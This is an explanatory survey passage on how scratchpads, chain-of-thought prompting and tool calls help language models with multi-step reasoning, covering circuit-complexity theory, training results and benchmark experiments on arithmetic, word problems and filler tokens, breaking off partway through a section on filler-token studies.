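# Scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompting and tool use in language models: how far they repair multi-step reasoning, and what happens in conversation

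## The weakness and the three remedies

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces the words that come next. A model that writes fluently can still make mistakes on a problem where each step depends on the result of the one before, if it has to give the answer at once. Researchers have three main remedies. The model can write down intermediate results in a fixed format (a scratchpad), work towards the answer in ordinary sentences (a chain of thought), or hand part of the work to another program, such as a calculator (a tool call).

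Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from settings where the model receives a complete problem and has all the room it needs to work before it answers. In conversation, facts arrive a few at a time, people change their minds, and someone is waiting for a reply. Whether the gains carry over to conversation is a separate question.

### How a language model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI suggests counting a token of English text as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. How a word is split into tokens depends on its spelling, its capitals and the text around it. For example, "red" with a space in front of it can be a different token from "red" without one.

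A language model runs one forward pass to produce each token. The text so far enters as lists of numbers, one list per token, which pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer gathers information for every position from the positions before it, an operation called attention, and then does further computation on the result. The model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes how this token is added to the text, becoming part of the model's next input, and how the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

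The context is the text that a pass can read, including the question, any earlier messages and the model's own output. In current systems it can be very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 128,000 of which can be new output.

A language model has a fixed number of layers. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26, and it uses all of them for every token, whether it is finishing a proverb or is halfway through a long division. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another in a single pass through the model. Across models with published weights, that length rises mostly with the number of layers, and it has grown slowly in recent years.

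The looped transformer is an exception, because it runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Repeating the whole stack k times makes the pass k times as deep. According to Sheffield and colleagues, some reporting suggests that GPT-6 Astra may work this way, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has put the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even a looped model does limited sequential work before each token.

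### Problems made of dependent steps

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that the problem does not supply. For example, if Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, finding his new total requires first calculating how many balls he bought (2 × 3 = 6) and then adding them to the five he had (5 + 6 = 11). State tracking means keeping an accurate record of something's condition as it changes. If a coin starts heads up, Maybelle flips it and Shalonda does not, the task is to determine whether it is still heads up. The events are given in order, so there is nothing to plan, but one missed flip makes the final answer wrong. Both examples come from the chain-of-thought paper described below.

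A forward pass is badly suited to problems in which each step depends on the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that a pass does a vast amount of computation in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence. A result computed in the tenth layer is available only to the layers above it, so each dependent step uses up some of the network's depth, and widening the network doesn't make up for this. The number of layers is also fixed, so a hard question gets no more sequential computation than an easy one.

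Addition shows the problem because we write numbers from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 29 + 57, the first digit of the answer is 8 instead of 7 only because 9 + 7 is more than ten. A model that answers directly must therefore add the units before it writes anything. In longer sums, the first digit can depend on the last, as in 49,999 + 1, where the carry changes every digit.

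A direct answer can still be right. A model may be large enough to have memorised the answers to all the small cases. Addition is also a mild example of the problem, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that low-depth circuits exist for it, so a network could learn to work out the carries largely in parallel. The difficulty grows with the number of steps that must be done one after another.

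A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a result computed near the top cannot return to the bottom within the same pass. Once the model writes that result as a token, the next pass can process it through every layer. All three remedies use this to get around the limit.

### The scratchpad

In *Show Your Work* (November 2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues proposed changing the task but not the network. They gave the explanation above, that the model had to do the whole computation in one pass and could not use more computation on a harder problem. They took a known procedure, wrote out its intermediate steps as text, and trained models to produce those steps before the answer. At test time the model saw only the problem and had to write the steps itself.

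The example is the sum 29 + 57, written with spaces between the digits so that each digit is a separate token. The digits still to be added come before the comma, the finished digits of the answer come after it, and the number after "C:" is the carry.

| What the model writes | What the line records |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Every digit is still waiting, the space after the comma is empty, and the carry starts at 0. |
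| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | The units are finished. 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes after the comma and the carry becomes 1. The 9 and the 7 drop out. |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | The tens are finished. 2 + 5 plus the carried 1 makes 8, which goes in front of the 6. The carry returns to 0. |
| `0 8 6` | No digits are left, so the final carry, 0, goes to the front. |
| `8 6` | This is the answer proper, which follows a marker that closes the scratchpad. |

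To write each line of the scratchpad, the model uses the line above it and adds one column. A ten-digit sum needs more lines, but each involves the same small operation. But the output is longer. A direct answer to 29 + 57 takes two tokens, and so two forward passes, while the scratchpad takes about thirty.

Scratchpads also suit state tracking. For short Python programs, Nye and colleagues had the model write each line of code in the order it runs, followed by the value of every variable at that point. Space was limited in 2021, so they used only problems whose scratchpads fit into 512 tokens.

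### Chain-of-thought prompting

A scratchpad requires someone to know the procedure and turn it into a format, and for many problems nobody has done so. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final answer. They elicited such chains without further training by putting a handful of worked examples before the question, typically eight, each with a question, the reasoning in plain sentences and the answer. In the tennis-ball example, the reasoning takes three short sentences, which give the number of balls Roger started with, the number the cans add, and the sum. A large enough model then answers the new question in the same way.

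In their worked solution to the coin example, Wei and colleagues count the flips instead of following the coin from person to person. There is one flip, an odd number, so the coin shows tails. A chain of thought can use this kind of shortcut, whereas a scratchpad follows the procedure its designer chose.

Wei and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues with the earlier idea of solving word problems through steps written in sentences. Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to do this in 2017, whereas chain-of-thought prompting gets the steps from an existing model using only examples in the prompt. Soon the examples became optional too. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, dates the use of the instruction to "think step by step" without examples to a paper of May 2022. The scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers both reported gains over direct answers, but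 the size of the gains varied widely from task to task.

### Tool calls

Tool use, the third remedy, came into general use last, but its beginnings overlap with the others. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021), published a month before the scratchpad paper, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues marked the calculations inside written solutions to school maths problems. Whenever a model used one of these marks, a calculator supplied the result in place of the model's own next tokens. In *Toolformer* (February 2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues generalised the idea by training a model to call a calculator, a calendar, a translation system, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search, and to choose when to do so.

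A tool call is text. In *Toolformer*, the model writes the tool's name and input, here Calculator and 29 + 57, followed by an arrow. The surrounding software then stops the model, runs the calculator, inserts 86 into the text and lets the model continue. Current products do the same in a more structured way. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide divides the exchange between a model and the application that uses it into five steps. For this sum, with a tool that could be named "add", the steps would run as follows.

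1. The application sends the model the question, along with a description of "add" and the two numbers it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name "add" and the inputs 29 and 57. No addition has happened yet.
3. The application reads the call and runs its own code, which returns 86.
4. The application sends a second request containing the tool description, the original question, the call and the result.
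5. The model, with 86 now in its context, writes the reply.

When a model uses a calculator, it has to recognise that a sum is needed, copy two numbers correctly and copy the result back, while the calculator does the addition. This changes the executor, meaning whatever carries out the steps once they are written, from the model itself, as with a scratchpad, to an outside program. The calculator will not make carrying errors, but it will compute the wrong sum if the model gives it one. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the model still has to arrive at 5 + 2 × 3. If it writes 5 + 2 + 3, the calculator will correctly return 10, but the answer to the problem is 11.

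### Reasoning models

The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, whatever their form, can be called a trace. Until 2024, models usually wrote a trace because someone had trained them to use a particular format, supplied examples or added an instruction. In 2021, Nye and colleagues suggested that models could instead learn to use a scratchpad through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. A model would earn a reward for a correct answer, and the reward would be smaller the more tokens it had used.

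On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) counts as the first of the "reasoning models". OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training the model by large-scale reinforcement learning, after which it writes a long chain of thought before it responds, without being prompted to. The user sees only a summary of this chain. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, recent models can also continue their chain of thought between tool calls, and developers pay for the reasoning tokens although they cannot read them. GPT-6 Astra has a reasoning-effort setting with five levels, from low to max.

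### What a scratchpad was expected to add

Nye and colleagues listed four advantages that they hoped for, and these remain the usual explanation of why written steps should help.

When a model writes out its steps, the amount of computation can grow with the problem. Each generated token takes another forward pass, so a longer sum gets more passes. If the model answers directly, a long sum gets hardly any more passes than a short one.

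Written steps also store intermediate values. When a model answers an addition problem directly, it has to hold any carries in its activations, along with everything else it is computing in that pass. If it writes them on a scratchpad, they become part of the context, and later passes can look them up through attention.

The third expectation is that writing out the steps keeps small errors from building up. Inside the network a carry is a pattern of continuous values, which can be slightly off, and slight errors can accumulate over a long computation. Writing forces a choice among tokens, so a value that was nearly 1 becomes exactly "1" and the next step starts without the error. But if the carry is written as "0" when it should be "1", every later line builds on a wrong digit. Cobbe and colleagues had raised this objection a month earlier. They argued that a model that writes one token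 after another has no mechanism for correcting itself, and that a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. According to OpenAI, o1 learns in training to recognise its mistakes and try another approach, which would answer the objection but make the trace longer.

Finally, people can read the steps, find where a calculation went wrong and revise the format, which Nye and colleagues found useful. Checking is simple when a scratchpad copies a known procedure, since each line is either right or wrong. Wei and colleagues made a weaker claim about reasoning in ordinary language. They wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have arrived at its answer, but that a full account of the computation behind that answer remained an open question.

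## What theory says intermediate steps can add

Theorists have proved a good deal about what a transformer gains by writing out its steps, and many of the proofs use the same puzzle. It is easiest to picture with cups. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps two of them, then another two, and so on, and at the end asks for the order. Four swaps might go like this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
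|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| places 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| places 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

The order of the swaps matters. If the swap of places 2 and 3 came first and the others stayed in the same order, the cups would end up as D A E C B. This makes the puzzle harder than Wei and colleagues' coin puzzle, where only the number of flips matters. Researchers usually let a single move rearrange all five cups, but any such move can be made with at most four swaps, so the puzzle is essentially the same.

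### Circuits and their depth

Theorists work out what a network could compute by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a set of simple gates wired together, each of which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a one or a zero. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another's outputs can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited hardware.

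Complexity classes group problems by how the resources they need grow with the input length, n. The circuits in this table all have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n².

| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth. AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which give 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Counting, multiplying, sorting, the coin |
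| NC1 | Depth that grows with the logarithm of n. Each gate takes at most two inputs. | The five cups |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of n | Following arrows from point to point when each point has one arrow out |
| P | A computer whose running time stays below a fixed power of n | Finding the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. TC0 is provably larger than AC0, but nobody knows whether even TC0 and P are different (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

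The cup puzzle is in NC1 because moves can be combined in pairs. A circuit merges moves 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, moves 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then merges the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand moves take ten rounds and two thousand take eleven. A TC0 circuit would have to use the same number of rounds for every length. Such a circuit exists for four cups or fewer. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a TC0 circuit for it would make the two classes equal. Most theorists believe the classes differ, a conjecture written as TC0 ≠ NC1.

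### One pass and many passes

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual proof that a single pass is a shallow circuit. They build a small circuit for each operation in a transformer layer. Attention is the difficult one because it combines numbers from all n positions, but majority gates can add n numbers in fixed depth. They join the layers' circuits end to end. Since the number of layers is fixed, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. A transformer that answers in a single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no such transformer can solve the cups problem at every length, regardless of training.

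Suppose the model writes down the new order after every swap, as in the right-hand column of the table of cups. To write the next line, it looks up only the line it has just written and the next swap in the question, then exchanges two letters. The thousandth swap takes no more work than the first. If the vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 possible orders, each pass does exactly one swap.

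### How many steps add how much

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain from intermediate steps depends on the number of tokens a model may write before its answer.

If the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. For a thousand swaps, it would allow about ten tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a model can't solve problems outside L, and they found no concrete problem that logarithmic steps help to solve. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tightened the limit to TC0 itself for one common way of storing numbers. They argue that a circuit can check every possible trace in parallel. If the model writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible traces. For each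 trace, the circuit checks at every position at once whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. Exactly one trace passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. The number of possible traces grows only polynomially with the input length n, so the circuit keeps its polynomial size and fixed depth.

If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state as it goes. The cup game is an automaton with 120 states. A transformer can run it by writing one step per move, but can't run it without written steps unless TC0 = NC1.

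With a polynomial number of steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal's general result, ignoring logarithmic factors, is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer solves with t written steps, and TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine solves in t steps. A Turing machine is the standard theoretical model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. In the proof of the left-hand side, each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. The trace never shows the whole tape, so to find the symbol under the head, the model adds up the moves so far, finds the last time the head was in the same place, and looks up what the machine wrote there.

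Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention, a slightly altered normalisation step and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, got a similar result for ordinary attention and low-precision numbers. A common 16-bit format is enough for contexts up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but the network has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

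### One gate per token

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The model works through the gates in order, writing the value of one gate per token. Attention fetches the two values that the gate needs, and the rest of the layer applies AND, OR or NOT. Each written value goes back into the bottom layer, so T written steps allow about T computations in a row. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the network, so it needs a different network for each input length.

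Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, with various numbers of layers, on four tasks. Some of the models had to write the intermediate results before the answer. Written results also give a model more to learn from. To separate this benefit from that of the extra passes, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results while reading the question, without writing them down for later use.

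- In modular addition, the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 7. This is in TC0, and shallow networks managed moderately long lists without writing anything. Written steps still did much better, especially on long lists.
- In permutation composition, which is the cup puzzle, models that wrote nothing mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. Models that wrote the order after each move solved it.
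- In iterated squaring, the model squares a number, takes the remainder after dividing by a prime, and repeats. With written steps, even a network with one layer could do it perfectly. Cryptographers assume that this kind of calculation has no parallel shortcut, although Li and colleagues' version, with numbers below 1,000, does not strictly meet the conditions for that assumption.
- In the circuit value problem, the model receives a circuit and has to give the output of its last gate. Written steps helped most when the network had few layers.

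The pattern fits the theory well, but the researchers supplied correct steps throughout training. The tests show that a small network can learn to carry out a procedure it is shown step by step, which is easier than finding one.

### What does not depend on the conjecture

If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, fixed-depth circuits could solve the cup puzzle at every length, and the theorems would no longer show a gap on that puzzle between answering directly and writing out intermediate steps.

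Part of the case for written steps doesn't depend on a conjecture. Real networks store numbers with a fixed number of digits. Llama 2, for example, reads up to 4,096 tokens in a 16-bit format that has no value between 256 and 258, so it can't spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. Li and colleagues proved that transformers with fixed precision can solve only problems in AC0 when they answer without intermediate steps. Determining whether a coin has been flipped an odd number of times is provably outside AC0, but a transformer can do it by writing out steps in proportion to the number of flips. The same is true of the cups problem, because any method that solves it also solves the coin problem, by swapping places 1 and 2 for every flip and looking at the result.

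The argument has another gap, because a problem outside TC0 only has to defeat each shallow circuit on some inputs. A model that answered directly might still be right nearly all the time. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) closed this gap for the cups, using a slightly stronger form of the conjecture. An even number of swaps can produce 60 orders. As the list of moves grows, the accuracy of any transformer that runs a fixed number of passes falls towards 1 in 60, the same as guessing among those orders. The same limit applies to a model that writes a full trace if someone replaces the trace with filler before it answers.

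### How short a trace can be

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, so it matters how far developers can shorten them. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum trace lengths without relying on any unproved conjecture. Their proofs apply to hard attention, a simplified form in which each attention unit takes input from one earlier position instead of a weighted mixture of many.

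Their proof for the coin starts by supposing that the trace is much shorter than the list of flips. Each token in the trace can then depend on only part of the list, and some of the flips can be fixed so that every attention unit lands on one of them. These fixed flips determine everything the model writes, including the answer, while most of the flips are still undecided. But the coin's final state depends on every flip, so the model must be wrong for some values of the undecided flips. The trace therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the number of flips. The same holds for the cups and for any other automaton whose problem lies outside AC0.

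Amiri and colleagues found similar limits for multiplication, finding the median of a list and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, they designed a trace whose length grows as N log N, much more slowly than the N² of the school method. A trace made only of dots doesn't help with the coin task, because it would have to be longer than any fixed power of the input length.

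These bounds concern how trace length grows with the length of the problem, so they don't rule out shortening a trace by a constant factor. In Amiri and colleagues' tests on lists of up to 500 coin flips, models still succeeded when their traces gave only every second or third result. When He and colleagues tried the same with the cups, models did no better than guessing unless the trace recorded every move. The bounds cover the worst case and apply only to hard attention. It is an open question whether ordinary attention allows much shorter traces that a model can also learn.

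### Whether training finds the procedure

Even when a theorem shows that some set of weights would let a transformer solve a problem, training may never find those weights. The coin-flip problem and multiplication are both in TC0, so in principle one pass could be enough, yet transformers struggle to learn them on long inputs without written steps. Amiri and colleagues trace this to sensitivity, meaning how often a change to one input symbol changes the answer. Earlier work by Hahn and Rofin found that the weights that solve highly sensitive problems occupy very small regions of weight space, which training tends to miss. Written steps can therefore help even with problems that don't require them in theory.

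Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find a step-by-step procedure. Their problems are lists of lines such as b = g(a), where the action g turns the value of a into the value of b. The model gets the starting value and writes the others one at a time. In the cups example, this means following one cup, where the value is the cup's place.

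How far the skill extends depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as when a clock hand moves forward by some number of hours, training on problems of one and two steps is enough for far longer ones, up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With cups, the skill extends only to a fixed multiple of the training length. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move the cup in place 2 to place 3, and these similar rearrangements draw attention away from the right line. Huang and colleagues proved that self-training overcomes this limit. The model writes traces for problems somewhat longer than those it has trained on, then trains on those traces. Each repetition doubles the length it can handle.

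The proof makes strong assumptions. The network has a single layer and no positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Huang and colleagues fix most of the attention weights at zero. They teach the network to apply one action, then to find the right line, and they supply the correct earlier results at every step. The vocabulary grows without limit, so that each variable in a problem has its own name. Commercial models aren't trained this way. Still, in their experiments the network extended much further on clock-like problems than on cup-like ones, as the theory predicts.

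*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), suggests that the growing vocabulary matters a great deal. With a fixed set of symbols and standard positional encodings, a transformer that must generalize to traces longer than those it was trained on can't solve problems outside TC0, even if it writes out its steps. This limit no longer applies if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. The difficulty comes from having to copy the same material repeatedly and find the latest mention of something. Kraus and colleagues found that signpost tokens help models generalize to longer problems. In the cups example, a signpost might be a new label on each line of the trace.

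Supplying correct steps is also less essential than Huang and colleagues' proof might suggest. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, on a task that requires following a chain of links. If the training data include enough easy examples, the model learns to follow the chain one link at a time. Models trained this way on chains of length 4, 8 and 12 reached very high accuracy. The theory also predicts that the skill carries over to problems with more steps than any in training.

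A trace is also text that the model has to read back, which gets harder as it grows. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku by writing out a systematic search. A six-layer network trained on traces of up to 16,384 tokens began to fail well before that length. Storing its numbers at twice the precision made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem. The model could also stop at intervals, summarize the current position, discard the earlier text and continue from the summary. A larger network that did this was trained on traces of at most 4,096 tokens, yet it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

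### Inputs of ordinary length

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and tracking the cups takes only about one more round of merging each time the number of moves doubles. Brösamle and Eckstein give a construction that runs any finite automaton in a single pass on inputs up to a chosen length, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of that length. In principle, a network with a few dozen layers could follow a very long series of moves without writing intermediate steps.

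He and colleagues trained small networks on the cup puzzle with no trace, but with the correct running result as a target after every move. Networks with two layers tracked about 8 moves correctly, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the distance. Networks that wrote a trace were right every time, even on the longest lists tested, which had 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the trace with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

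They also described the puzzle in words to Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full trace, the largest model they tested got 62 per cent right after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. Without a trace, no model got more than 3 per cent right, even after four rotations. A small network trained for the task can follow far more than four rotations in one pass, so the depth limit can't explain this failure. The models did just as badly without a trace on two other 60-state puzzles that TC0 circuits can solve.

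## Experiments with and without written steps: arithmetic and word problems

To measure how much written steps help, researchers give a model the same problems twice, once asking for an immediate answer and once letting it write first. Early experiments on arithmetic found large gains. Later work examined which tasks benefit and whether a model needs the steps themselves or only the extra tokens.

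### Addition, polynomials and short programs

Nye and colleagues took pretrained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a single task) on 100,000 sums with numbers of one to eight digits. Some models learned to give the total straight away, and others learned to write the column-by-column scratchpad first. The test included new sums of the same lengths and longer ones with nine- and ten-digit numbers.

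Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do the sums, but models without one could not, even at a billion parameters. On the longer sums, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

A scratchpad also shows the model every carry during training, so it might help only because it is better training material. To check this, Nye and colleagues took models trained with the scratchpad and trained them again to answer directly. These did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so better training material is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

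They then tried two harder tasks with larger models, either giving the model only a few solved examples in its prompt or fine-tuning it.

| Task | Preparation | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |

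For a polynomial such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad lists the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. The Python programs were short and computer-generated, with small numbers, simple loops and "if" statements, and the model had to predict the result. The 26.5 per cent score depends on lenient marking, and with strict marking it was close to zero. Models that had only seen examples kept the variable's old name in the last line of the trace, where the format required "output", and the researchers still accepted the answer if the value was right.

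The scratchpad did worse than direct prediction in one comparison. Nye and colleagues trained models to predict the outputs of programs written by people, using only 374 problems with three inputs each, and counted a problem as solved if the model predicted all three outputs. Direct prediction solved 10.3 per cent of problems and the scratchpad 5.1 per cent, although the scratchpad was slightly ahead on single inputs, at 24.6 per cent against 22.0. With the scratchpad, the model had to write out all of a program's variables after every line, and about a thousand examples were probably too few to learn that.

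More data reversed the result. The model wrote 80 candidate programs for each training problem, and the researchers ran them to get correct traces, which are useful for training even when the program doesn't solve the problem. With about 17,000 new programs, the scratchpad model rose to 17.3 per cent and the direct model fell to 5.1. Adding hundreds of thousands of traces from a public collection of code and millions of single-line examples raised the scratchpad model to 26.6 per cent.

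### School maths problems

GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems, like the one about Roger's tennis balls. Wei and colleagues tested several models on it after giving them the same eight example questions, either with only the answers or with the reasoning written out as well.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
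| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models did worse with a chain of thought than without one. They wrote fluent sentences that did not follow from one another, and often did not reach an answer. Wei and colleagues read 45 of the mistakes made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that most were misreadings of the question or missing steps. The largest PaLM avoided many of these mistakes.

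The gain also grew with the number of steps. On problems that need a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1 per cent with or without written steps, so it had little room to improve. On a set that needs several operations, written steps raised its score from 42.2 to 94.7 per cent.

The wording of the examples mattered less than one might expect, at least for arithmetic. Three people each wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored between 14.3 and 17.6 per cent on GSM8K, depending on whose reasoning was in the prompt. A deliberately terse version of the reasoning scored 11.1 per cent, still well above the 6.5 per cent for direct answers.

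Kojima and colleagues (2022) told models to "think step by step" without giving any examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with and without examples on 14 newer models and found that the two kinds performed about equally well.

### What the steps contribute

A chain of thought is longer than a direct answer, usually contains an equation, and may help the model recall relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues changed what the model wrote to test whether each of these differences could explain why a chain of thought helps. The results below are for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K and on MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems.

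| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

Asking the model for only an equation helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is turning the question into an equation. So written reasoning seems to do more than get the model to write down the right calculation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 per cent more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking 25 per cent of the minutes instead of the points. The expression happens to equal 9, the correct total, but the model answered 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it worked out 4 × 1.25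 = 5 points for the second 20 minutes and then got 9.

The dots gave the model as many extra characters as the equation would have had, but nothing to read back. They made no difference, so extra forward passes alone were not enough in this model. Putting the reasoning after the answer tested whether the worked examples only help the model recall useful knowledge. The examples still contained all the reasoning, but the model had to answer before writing its own, and the gain disappeared.

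These gains were modest, about eight points on GSM8K from a low starting point. Still, on the harder problems the full reasoning scored more than twice as high as a direct answer, while all the alternatives scored about the same as a direct answer.

Wrong reasoning in the examples can also lower accuracy. *Text and Patterns* (2022) tested this with questions about whether a player and an action belong to the same sport. When the examples paired actions with the wrong sport, accuracy was just under 50 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for direct answers. The model copied the form of the reasoning but filled it with false facts, which led it to wrong answers.

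### Extra tokens with no content

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that having a model write dots in place of reasoning steps did not improve its answers, and other researchers soon got the same result with Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Such filler could in principle help, because the network runs all its layers at every dot and later positions can use what it computes there. But dots don't allow a longer sequence of dependent steps, as written results do.

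In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a task on which filler dots do help. The model gets a list of items such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit position, ignoring tens. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. One way to solve it is to add up every pair and then look for a third item that cancels the sum. The pairs can be added independently, so the model can use each dot to add a different pair.

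Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on a mixture of examples, some with the pair sums written out and some with dots in their place. It reached 100 per cent with dots but scored poorly without them, even with five times as much training. When they trained on traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning, the network did not learn to use the dots. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although nothing in the design of transformers prevented it.

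By the end of 2025 some large models did benefit from filler tokens or repeats of the problem, with no special training. Greenblatt (December 2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian ones. Older, better-known problem sets were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90 per cent of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised them. Greenblatt then made the models answer immediately, starting their replies with "Answer:" where the software allowed it.

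Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent right with no filler and 51 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Dots, meaningless Latin and repeating the question five times gave nearly the same result as the numbers. One reader suggested that the gain might come from the prompt signalling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this by promising filler in the prompt and then leaving it out. The score was 45.8 per cent, so the tokens themselves made the difference. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did not improve.

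When allowed a trace of up to 12,000 tokens, the same model solved 90.6 per cent of the problems. The gain from filler was therefore about an eighth of the gain from a real trace.

Two later studies examined what happens during the filler. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 small systems of equations. A shortened example is "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The model has to find 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31 to 61 per cent.

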